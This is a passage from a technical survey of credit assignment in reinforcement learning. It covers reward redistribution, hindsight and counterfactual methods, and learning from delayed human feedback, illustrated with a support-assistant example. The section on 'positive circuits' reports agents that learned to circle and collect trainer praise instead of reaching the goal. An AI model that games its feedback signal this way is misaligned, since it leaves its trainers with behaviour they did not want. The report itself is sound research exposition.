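$$\min_{\hat r}\; \sum_{\text{episodes}} \Big( \text{score} - \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t) \Big)^2$$

Suppose faultless conversations score 0.9, those with only the wrong advice score 0.3, and those with only a curt reply score 0.8. Least squares then assigns a penalty of 0.6 to the wrong advice and 0.1 to the curt reply. But if the two faults always occurred together, such conversations would score 0.2, and any split of the 0.7 penalty between them would fit equally well. To estimate each penalty, the company would need some conversations with only one of the faults, no matter how many it had with both.

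Efroni and colleagues prove bounds on *regret*, the total return an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. The bounds grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. They also grow with the number of possible states, which is practically unlimited in written conversation.

An even simpler method gives every step in an episode the same credit. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) do this with iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR) in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. The reward for an action in a given state is the average return of all past episodes that contained that action in that state, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This can separate good actions from bad ones because different episodes contain different actions. In the support case, the correct advice averages 0.9 and the wrong advice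 0.3. A goodbye that follows both averages 0.7, provided the system treats it as the same action in the same state. IRCR needs no extra network. When states rarely recur, it uses the return of the single episode and relies on the value network to generalise between similar states.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, combine the two ideas. They observe that least squares has far fewer scores than steps, so many sets of rewards fit the data and some are useless for learning. It's also expensive to process every step of a long episode for one score. Their method, RRD, samples K of the T steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards, and multiplies by T/K to estimate the total. On average, the loss then equals the ordinary least-squares loss plus a penalty:

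$$L_{\text{RRD}} = L_{\text{least squares}} + \mathrm{E}\left[ T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\,\frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right) \right]$$

Var(r̂) measures how much the predicted rewards vary within an episode. The penalty disappears when K = T. If K = 1 and all episodes have the same length, the best solution is IRCR's uniform credit, apart from a constant factor.

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and K = 64. RRD generally learned faster than RUDDER and IRCR and ended with better policies. It did worse on most tasks without the penalty, which favors even rewards. That benefit is plausible for a walking robot, which makes a little progress at every step. If one message ruins a conversation, though, the same penalty would also lower the rewards for turns that did no harm.

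These methods also lack RUDDER's final correction, so the policy trains only on the fitted rewards. If the fit is wrong, the totals are wrong too, and the best policy under the fitted rewards may not be the best one under the real scores.

### Scores that are not a simple sum

Suppose an agent has to pick up the right key and then choose the right door, and scores 1 if it does both and 0 otherwise. If the state at the door doesn't show which key the agent is carrying, no fixed rewards for keys and doors can add up to the scores. The two matching pairs (right with right, wrong with wrong) would have to total 1 and the two mixed pairs 0, but both totals are sums of the same four rewards. If all four combinations are equally common, the best least-squares fit predicts 0.75 for success, 0.25 for each half-success and −0.25 for a double failure, and it rewards the right door as much after the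 wrong key as after the right one.

RUDDER can handle this case because its LSTM stores which key the agent took. The LSTM predicts a return of 0.5 after the right key, and the choice of door then raises or lowers that prediction by 0.5. After the wrong key, it predicts 0 whichever door the agent chooses.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) partly relax the assumption in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*. Their method, Diaster, cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a network to give each piece a reward, so that the two rewards add up to the episode's score. A piece's reward need not be the sum of rewards for its steps. A step's credit is how much adding that step raises the network's reward for the episode so far, and a second network averages this credit over different histories.

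On seven MuJoCo tasks, Diaster clearly outperformed RUDDER and learned faster than RRD and IRCR on most, though it was slightly behind both on one. It worked best with one or five cuts, and poorly with no cuts or a cut after every step. But the rewards for the two pieces still have to add up to the original reward, so a cut between the key and the door leads to the same contradiction.

The MuJoCo experiments provide little evidence about such scores, because the researchers hide the simulator's step rewards and report their sum at the end of the episode, so a perfect decomposition exists by construction. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which by default treats the steps of an episode as an unordered set. The paper suggests adding information about each step's position when rewards depend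 on history, but does not do this in its experiments.

### When the last state explains everything

Including the whole history in the state avoids the problem with the key but can create another, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call *explaining away*. If the last state records everything that affects the score, a network can predict the score from that state alone. The earlier actions that led to the score then get no credit.

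A conversation transcript is such a record. At turn 20 it still contains the wrong advice from turn 3, so a reward of 0.3 for the last turn and zero for all others fits the customer's rating exactly. This is a valid solution for the least-squares methods, even though it moves none of the reward to earlier turns.

RUDDER addresses the problem by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps. In the Atari experiments, the network received the changes in the pixels along with the current frame. The natural equivalent for a conversation would be to show the network only the new message at each turn and rely on its memory for the earlier ones.

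Spurious rewards are harder to eliminate. A network without memory has to predict the return afresh at every step, and any fluctuation in its predictions becomes a reward. An LSTM is less prone to this because it learns to update its memory mainly when something affects the expected return, and because errors in consecutive predictions tend to cancel. Arjona-Medina and colleagues still list spurious rewards among RUDDER's limitations. They add that LSTMs work poorly on extremely long sequences, and that training one may not be worthwhile when rewards arrive promptly.

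RUDDER also can't learn what matters from episodes that all have the same return. Selvakumar's version starts training the LSTM only after it has collected more than 256 episodes and seen at least two different returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest adding episodes played by human experts, which may contain successes that the agent would rarely find by itself.

### Using what a language model already knows

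Another way to reduce the data needed is to specify in advance what is likely to matter. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4o a description of a task and asked it to write a program that extracts a few relevant quantities from each state. Least squares is then needed only to estimate how those quantities affect the score.

For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, the programs reduced 376 numbers to an average of about six, covering qualities such as height, stability and safe control. These new numbers had an average correlation of 0.49 with the simulator's true step reward, compared with 0.20 for the original numbers. Only 40 per cent of the programs for this task ran on the first attempt, so the method returns the error messages to GPT-4o until the code works.

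The method, LaRe, did better than RRD, IRCR and Diaster on four MuJoCo tasks. It matched or beat agents trained on the simulator's own step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to LaRe accounting for factors, such as stability, that those rewards leave out. The tasks are standard public benchmarks, so GPT-4o's training data may have included their reward functions. The researchers also tested LaRe on a new task of their own.

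*RREDCoT* (2026) treats a language model's reasoning as the episode. It applies RUDDER's optimality condition to segments of that reasoning and uses known reference answers to estimate the action values the condition requires. This works for questions with a right answer, but the support company has no reference answer for how satisfied a customer should be.

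## Can a learner tell which actions caused the outcome?

Reward redistribution assigns reward to the steps where the expected outcome changed, but the agent may not have caused the change. Suppose the customer mentions at turn 8 that her router has just stopped working. An accurate RUDDER network then predicts a lower rating, and turn 8 gets a negative reward whatever the assistant writes.

Agents also get credit for good luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, a beginner at football, who plays badly in a match that her team wins because her new teammate Megan is very good. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and the odds were even beforehand, a policy gradient method gives everything Alice did an advantage of 1, so it makes her mistakes more likely. This evens out over many matches with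 different teammates, because Megan's strength doesn't depend on how Alice plays. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) makes the same point with two people who buy lottery tickets, only one of whom wins. It splits the return into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part outside its control.

### Comparing successes with ordinary behaviour

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how likely each earlier action was, given what happened. They divide this *hindsight probability* h by the probability π that the policy gives to the action anyway. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the factor by which the action changes the chance of the outcome:

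$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid s)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B equally often and succeeds in 40 of 100 episodes, and that 80 per cent of the successes followed A:

| | Episodes | Successes | Share of successes | Ratio | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
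| Action A | 50 | 32 | 80% | 1.6 | 64% |
| Action B | 50 | 8 | 20% | 0.4 | 16% |

Multiplying the overall success rate of 40 per cent by 1.6 gives 64 per cent for A, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives 16 per cent for B. The difference can be attributed to the actions only because the agent chose at random. If strong players had picked A and beginners B, the same table would partly reflect the players' skill.

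In this example the ratio only rearranges the counts. It becomes more useful in longer episodes with many rewards, where Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, S_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_k\right]$$

Here S_k is the state k steps later, R_k is the reward there, and h_k is the probability that the agent took action a, given that it reached S_k. Subtracting the value of s gives the advantage and reduces each ratio by 1. A reward in a state that action a makes neither more nor less likely therefore gets zero weight, whereas in Monte Carlo learning it adds noise. The average includes all episodes from s, whichever action the agent took, so one episode can update the estimates for every action. In the example above, a success after B still has a weight of 1.6 in the estimate for A and 0.4 in the estimate for B.

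Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this method on small tasks. In one, the first action determines whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or −1, and the states in between look alike and give random rewards. Of the methods they compared, this method performed best as the noise in those rewards increased.

The hindsight probabilities are usually unknown, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out, so the agent has to estimate them. It can train a classifier to predict the action from the current state and a later one. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is easier than modelling the environment, partly because there are usually far fewer actions than states. That argument is weaker for a support assistant because each of its actions is a whole message.

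Transcripts cause a more basic problem, because every later state still contains what the assistant wrote at turn 3. Given such a state, that message has probability 1 and every other message has probability 0. The formula then gives the same averages as Monte Carlo learning, which still include the irrelevant rewards.

A second version avoids this by conditioning on the return G instead of a later state. It averages over episodes in which the agent took action a:

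$$A(s,a) = \mathrm{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G)}\right) G\right]$$

This holds only if every return the policy can produce is also possible after action a. If the wrong advice always led to exactly 0.3 and the correct advice to exactly 0.9, the condition would fail, and the formula would give the wrong advice an advantage of (1 − 1/3) × 0.3 = +0.2 instead of −0.4. Real ratings overlap more than that, but the method then has to learn how they vary. Because of this, this version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient method in the task with random rewards.

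Harutyunyan and colleagues left open whether their method scales to large neural networks, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines how to learn the hindsight probabilities from limited data. Mesnard and colleagues report some discouraging evidence from a task called Key-to-Door. In the first room, the agent can pick up a key, which earns no reward. In the second, it collects apples for immediate rewards. In the third, it can open a door for another reward, but only if it has the key. When every apple was worth the same, a standard policy gradient method with a learned value function solved the task perfectly, but both versions of hindsight credit assignment struggled with the apples as well as the door, possibly because their classifiers were inaccurate.

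### Following the agent's memory

The moments an agent later retrieves from memory are a clue to what mattered. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduces temporal value transport, a method that uses this clue. The agent stores a summary of every moment and learns to retrieve the ones that help it predict the coming return. In front of the door, that prediction depends on whether it has the key, so it retrieves memories from the first room. The algorithm then adds the value predicted at the door to the reward at the remembered moment, not to the rewards for apples collected in between. In a first-person version of Key-to-Door with highly variable apple rewards, only the agent with this mechanism learned to fetch the key reliably.

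Hung and colleagues call the method heuristic. When a task doesn't need long-term credit assignment, an unnecessary retrieval can still send value back and bias what the agent learns.

In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) train a network to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states stored in memory, plus a term for the current state. Whenever the agent reaches a state, it receives that state's learned contribution to later rewards, called its *synthetic return*, as an extra reward. In the Atari game Skiing, all the penalties for missed gates arrive at the end. The best run with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best run of Agent57, an earlier agent. But results varied substantially between runs.

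The network identifies states that predict a reward, but those states may not have caused it. As with the least-squares methods, nothing determines which of several equally predictive states gets the credit, a limitation that Raposo and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant always apologised one turn after giving the wrong advice, the network could assign the blame to the apology.

### Taking luck out of the baseline

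Mesnard and colleagues instead correct the expectation against which the agent judges the outcome. Before the match, Alice's team had an even chance. Once she knows how good Megan is, she should have expected a win, so her own play deserves almost no credit for it. Their method, counterfactual credit assignment, therefore replaces the usual value estimate with one that also takes a summary Φ of later events into account:

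$$\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(S_t, \Phi_t)$$

The summary must not contain any information about the action. Suppose a network outage in the fortnight after the support conversation lowers every rating by 0.2, so the customer gives 0.1 instead of 0.3. If the expected rating is the usual 0.7, the wrong advice gets an advantage of −0.6. If the summary includes the outage, the expected rating is 0.5 and the advantage is −0.4, the same as it would be without the outage. The bill for the exit fee also arrived after the conversation and predicts the rating even better, but it is a consequence of the wrong advice. If the summary included the bill too, the expected rating would be 0.1, the advantage would be zero, and the assistant would learn nothing.

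To enforce this condition, Mesnard and colleagues train a second network to guess the action from the state and the summary, then adjust the summary until it no longer improves the guess. In a version of Key-to-Door where apples are worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, the method learned quickly and consistently to open the door. The standard policy gradient method needed about 3 billion steps to open it 80 per cent of the time. On a simpler task, however, the new method did worse than the standard one when luck had little effect on the reward, because traces of the action remained in the summary.

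A more direct way to separate skill from luck is to replay the episode with different actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces some of the recorded actions with fresh choices from the policy and simulates what follows. Wherever the new run has the same state and action as the old one, it reuses the recorded result, so the luck they share cancels out when the method compares their returns. The method then divides the difference in returns among the actions using *Shapley values*, a formula from game theory that averages each player's contribution over all possible teams.

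In one test, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where a late action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Without extra noise in the rewards, several other methods did as well as the new method or better. With random noise added to every reward, the new method succeeded more often than all of them over 50 runs. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end in the same observation, so the first action can't be inferred from the final state.

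These training tasks are small enough that every state can be listed. Each replay also uses extra simulation. In a second test, with 16 replays per episode, the method needed fewer episodes than the other methods but more simulated steps in total. The support company can't replay its conversation with the customer.

### When the data cannot identify the cause

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, works out what an agent's records can and cannot establish. In the favourable case, the experimenter can restore the exact state before an action. They run the original action from there, then restore the state and run an alternative. The average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of

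$$\Delta = \mathrm{E}\big[R(\text{original action}) - R(\text{alternative}) \;\big|\; \text{same state, same protocol}\big]$$

The protocol includes how the agent behaves afterwards, how long the episode runs and who or what scores it. The answer also depends on what the action is compared with. The wrong advice at turn 3 lowers the expected rating by 0.6 compared with the correct advice, but by 0.4 compared with what the assistant would normally write there, which is wrong a third of the time. The 0.4 drop is the advantage given earlier.

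Restoring the state can be hard even when no person is involved. Feeding a saved transcript back into a language model doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's exact internal state, and it doesn't undo anything the agent changed in a database or on a website.

If nobody can restore the state, a text log may not reveal even whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin toss that determines the action. In a support setting, the coin could be a flag on the customer's account that the assistant sees but the log leaves out. Half the customers have the flag. The assistant offers those customers a refund and offers everyone else a repair. The conversations are otherwise identical, and every customer ends up satisfied, for a reward of 1. Two different worlds could produce this log:

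| | Customers with the flag | Customers without the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Offer and reward in the log | Refund: 1 | Repair: 1 |
| World 1: reward for the other offer | Repair: 0 | Refund: 1 |
| World 2: reward for the other offer | Repair: 1 | Refund: 0 |

In World 1, a refund satisfies every customer and a repair satisfies half, so offering a refund instead of a repair raises the average reward by 1/2. In World 2, these rates are reversed, so the same change lowers the average by 1/2. No one can tell from the log which world produced it, even with a million more conversations.

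According to Zhang, comparing logged actions requires two conditions. *Exchangeability* means that, among cases with the same recorded state, the choice of action is unrelated to how well each action would have worked. *Positivity* means that both actions sometimes occur in that state. Adding the flag to the log would restore exchangeability but not positivity, because customers with the flag never get a repair offer.

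Ordinary conversations with a language model can meet both conditions. If the assistant's message depends only on the logged transcript and random sampling, the sampling works like a small randomised experiment. With enough similar conversations, comparing the ratings after each kind of advice then gives the average effect of that advice. The comparison can still be wrong if only some customers answer the survey. For example, if a surprise bill makes angry customers especially likely to respond, the wrong advice will look worse than it was.

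A single late rating supports much less. The company can restart the assistant from turn 3, but it can't return the customer to that moment, let the next two weeks pass differently and ask her again. She might have given 0.9 after the correct advice, which would mean the mistake lowered her rating by 0.6, or she might give 0.3 to every support conversation, which would mean the mistake had no effect on it. Her rating and the transcript fit both possibilities. The unexpected bill makes the first more plausible, but that inference comes from knowing how people react to bills.

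The company could continue the conversation from turn 3 with a simulated customer, or use a reward model to score both versions. Zhang counts the simulated result as evidence about the simulation and the reward model's score as a prediction, unless someone has checked them against real interventions. To check the simulated customer, the company could choose at random between two acceptable answers in live conversations, then see whether the simulation predicts the difference in the ratings that arrive weeks later.

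## How can an agent learn from a person who reacts a moment late?

Credit assignment is easier if someone comments on the agent's actions as they happen, like the supervisor who follows the support chat live. But she reacts a moment late, so the training system still has to work out which message each comment is about.

### Learning to predict approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches an agent on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. From these presses the agent learns a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's feedback for action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

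$$a = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat H(s, a)$$

This agent considers only the feedback for its next action, so its discount factor is effectively zero. That would be hopeless with the rewards of chess, because almost every move earns nothing. But Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. A supervisor who knows about the exit fee disapproves of the wrong advice without waiting for the bill. Her press labels the message directly, and predicting such labels is ordinary supervised learning.

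The agent doesn't need random actions to explore, provided the trainer knows what she wants. If she keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted feedback falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. When she gives no feedback, the model doesn't change, since she may be satisfied or have looked away.

### Which step did the trainer mean?

If the agent acts several times a second, the trainer can't respond to one action before the next begins. TAMER handles this by treating the reaction delay as a random quantity with a known probability density f. The share of a press that goes to a past step is the probability that the delay falls within that step:

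$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here the step began t_i seconds before the press and ended t_{i−1} seconds before it. The shares add up to 1.

Knox and Stone used this rule in Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The car took a new action about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, since measurements of human response times suggest that nobody reacts in under 0.2. For a press at the end of a step, the shares are:

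| Step, counting back | Time before the press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 s | None | 0 |
| Second | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

A program that credited every press to the latest step would always credit the wrong one. If the assumed delays are correct, TAMER's rule gives, on average, about 34 per cent of the credit for a press to the step the trainer meant and the rest to neighbouring steps.

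The model then learns from a blend of the recent steps, weighted by their shares. Suppose each of the four steps has its own entry in the model, all predictions start at zero, and the step size is 0.5. A press worth −1 lowers the prediction for the second-latest step by 0.125 and the predictions for the two steps before it by 0.1875 each. Over many presses, the prediction for an action the trainer consistently dislikes falls further than the predictions for actions that merely happened near it.

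Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained them in Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task couldn't program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. One method that learns without a trainer had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, though the best such methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after 3,000 games or more. The Tetris result provides little evidence about reaction delay, because the agents placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement and the agents did not use the delay rule.

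Mountain Car did require the delay rule. The agents learned faster on average than a TD method with eligibility traces tuned for quick learning. In the first five episodes they also beat a version tuned for 20 episodes, and afterwards they were about level with it. Agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that version. Knox and Stone did not run the same agent without the delay rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

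### The same step can earn praise or punishment

TAMER's model makes one prediction for each action in each state. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they chose a model that could keep adjusting. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a trainer's opinion of an action depends on what the agent did before.

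They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for a mild electric shock, and 50, for praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but is longer than necessary. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that episode:

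| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback for the same step in the third |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | 9.8 |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on earlier behaviour and punish it otherwise. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

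MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage, which also measures an action against the current policy. That would explain why trainers praise less as an agent improves, since the advantage of a good action shrinks as the agent takes it more often. But the resemblance is not exact. A step that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, yet people who had seen the dog take only the detour gave it −18.3. They seem to have judged the step against the best route as well as the dog's past behavior.

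Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback f where a policy gradient method would put its estimated advantage. It assumes a fixed reaction delay of d steps and uses an eligibility trace to spread the feedback over still earlier actions:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla \log \pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

Here θ denotes the policy parameters. No value function is needed because the person's feedback takes its place. If the feedback is an advantage, any praise or blame that also gets assigned to earlier actions cancels out over time, as it does with GAE.

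MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. They set the delay to six steps, or 0.198 seconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, had one button for ordinary praise and another for strong praise, each with its own trace. The ordinary trace shrank by 5 per cent per step, so about a fifth of it remained after a second. The strong trace shrank by only 0.01 per cent per step, so more than four fifths of it remained after a minute, and one press could reward a long manoeuvre.

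With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one TAMER demonstration, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both appeared, it stayed still. The trainer praised this with a single press, and the robot drove off. TAMER had treated the single press as a lower score than the earlier burst, low enough to make driving forward look better. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. These results come from demonstrations by an expert trainer, not a measured comparison across many people.

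COACH can also go wrong, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. In their example, going left earns 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 now. Left is better only if the discount factor γ is above 0.6. If the trainer reports these rewards as they occur, COACH goes left whatever γ is, because it ignores discounting, and TAMER goes right, because it looks only at the next reward. Shah and colleagues prove that a version of COACH with discounting converges, at least to a local optimum or a saddle point, whether feedback takes the form of rewards, advantages or "correct" and "incorrect" labels. Their version has no reaction delay, so the proof assumes that all feedback arrives with the action it refers to.

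### Loops that collect praise

TAMER considers only immediate feedback, so the trainer has to approve or disapprove of every kind of step. An agent that maximised the sum of future feedback might need only to learn that reaching the goal is good, and could find the way by itself. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) investigated how far ahead an agent learning from human feedback should look. Earlier systems of this kind had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, lower than is usual with programmed rewards, and TAMER had used zero.

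A larger discount factor causes trouble because people tend to give more praise than punishment. In two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game. If an agent can walk in a circle and collect more praise than punishment each time round, it may prefer circling to reaching a goal that ends the episode. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

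Suppose a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, and a 19-step path to the goal earns 1 per step because the trainer approves of every step. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, while the path is worth only 17.4. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 5 and the path 8.6, so the agent heads for the goal. Potential-based shaping rules out such loops by making the rewards around them cancel out, but people's praise and punishment don't reliably do this.

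Knox and Stone first trained new agents to maximise the feedback predicted by the models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. With γ = 1, every model led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. The agents collected more predicted praise than short-sighted ones but never reached the top of the hill.

Those trainers had trained short-sighted agents and might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted one. In a second experiment, people trained agents in real time in a maze of 30 squares, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success again fell as γ rose. Of the 42 resulting feedback models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total. Trainers did try to adapt, and most gave more punishment than praise when γ was 0.99 or 1. One trainer, whose agent used a γ of 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked.

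Knox and Stone largely solved the problem with a small change to the task. When the agent reached the goal, they returned it to the start instead of ending the episode, so reaching the goal no longer cut off praise. Agents with γ = 0.99 then succeeded about as often as short-sighted ones and had learned more about the task. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal. Only 1 of 14 did so with γ = 0.9, and none with a lower γ.

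This worked in a maze small enough for the agent to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, an agent can usually update only the states near its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit, the median number of steps before an agent first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. Generous feedback had raised the values of nearby squares while distant ones remained at zero, so the agent stayed nearby. Knox and Stone therefore recommend short-sighted agents for practical use and consider far-sighted ones a subject for research.

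*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main theoretical contribution of this work is recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

### Scaling up to deep networks

The original TAMER used a linear model, which is too simple to learn from raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, one of the games on which RUDDER did well. They first trained part of the network, without human feedback, to compress two screen images from 51,200 numbers to 100, so only the rest of the network, which was much smaller, had to learn from the trainer.

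Deep TAMER also treats the delay differently. TAMER divides a press among recent steps, but Deep TAMER uses the full value of the press as the target for each step and weights the squared error by the probability that the trainer meant it:

$$\text{loss} = w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

Here h is the value of the press and w is the step's probability. Warnell and colleagues assumed a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds. At about 20 frames per second, each press labels 76 frames equally. To learn more from the feedback, the system stores every press with its frames and trains on random samples from this store as well as on new presses.

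Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a practice session. Six of the agents beat their trainers' own scores, and the other three matched them. Five people who used the original TAMER on the same images failed to produce a useful player. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods also learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. The comparison with TAMER mainly tests the network, since TAMER also allows for reaction delay.

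Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did the same for COACH. Deep COACH stores windows of up to ten steps, each ending with feedback, and computes a separate trace for each. The policy may have changed between storing a window and reusing it, so the method weights each action by its current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. The researchers assumed a delay of one step, just over a second, and slowed the game to give the trainer time to react.

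In Minecraft, Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edges of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it stopped frequently and sometimes got stuck switching between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to overlapping credit windows, which applied feedback meant for one turn to the opposite turn as well. However, two of the researchers did all the training, and they tested the patrol task only three times.

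*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens if an agent ignores the delay. The feedback came from a simulated observer, so the researchers could control the delay exactly. The observer approved of moves towards the goal of a small maze and disapproved of all others. Its feedback came immediately 30 per cent of the time, one step late 60 per cent of the time, and two steps late 10 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored the delay therefore attached 70 per cent of the feedback to the wrong move.

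Adding the feedback to the maze's own reward helped a standard agent learn when the feedback came without delay. With the delay, the same agent did about as well as one that received no feedback. Arakawa and colleagues warn that ignoring delay can make feedback harmful, though in these maze results the delay mainly removed the benefit.

Their own method, DQN-TAMER, learns two separate functions. Q̂ predicts the task's own long-term reward, and Ĥ predicts human feedback with an allowance for delay. The agent chooses the action that maximises

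$$\alpha_q\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat H(s,a)$$

Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step, so the person's opinion guides early exploration and the task's reward gradually takes over. DQN-TAMER outperformed the other methods even though it treated all three delays as equally likely, which suggests that a rough estimate of the delay can be enough. It also kept improving after the observer stopped giving feedback, whereas Deep TAMER stopped improving. But DQN-TAMER needs a task with its own reward, and the support company's assistant has only people's ratings.

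Recent work has focused more on trainers who leave, change their standards or make mistakes. *GUIDE* (2024) lets a trainer give a continuous score in real time, instead of occasional button presses, and uses the score as a reward. A model learns to predict these scores and takes over when the trainer leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) points out that people's standards shift during a session, so a score of 0.6 may mean something different ten minutes later. It converts the scores into comparisons between pieces of behaviour from the same short time window. If a trainer becomes stricter, both scores in a later pair fall, but their order can stay the same.

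*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) adds a filter for wrong feedback to Deep COACH. Given a small set of reliable examples, it learned with up to 40 per cent of the feedback wrong. These errors were equally likely in positive and negative feedback and did not depend on the situation, and the paper left a study with human trainers to future work. Errors from reaction delay do depend on the situation, because a late press is more likely to be credited to the wrong action when the agent has just changed what it is doing.

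### When the rating comes days later

All these methods assume that the person has a particular recent action in mind. The customer's rating, given two weeks after the chat, refers to the whole conversation. Suppose the chat had 20 turns, one per minute, and the company applied TAMER's rule with a delay of between one day and four weeks. Every turn would be equally likely to be the target, so each would get one twentieth of the rating. COACH's fixed shift would have to be accurate to within a minute over two weeks to pick out turn 3, and even that accuracy would not help if the customer had no single turn in mind. A live supervisor does react to a particular message, but she has to read it first, so a delay range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds would be far too short.

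The person also has to foresee an action's results, which the customer couldn't do before the bill arrived. Knox and Stone acknowledged in their original TAMER paper that their method might need changes for tasks where the results of behaviour come late.

Live trainers can also adjust their feedback as they watch the agent respond, praising it less once it has learned something and punishing it if it starts to circle. The customer gives one rating and never sees what the assistant learned from it. She also can't judge the assistant against its usual behaviour, as COACH assumes trainers do, because she has seen only one conversation. The company has to make that comparison itself, and the result is still a single score for all 20 turns.

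## How is a reward model trained when people judge only whole episodes?

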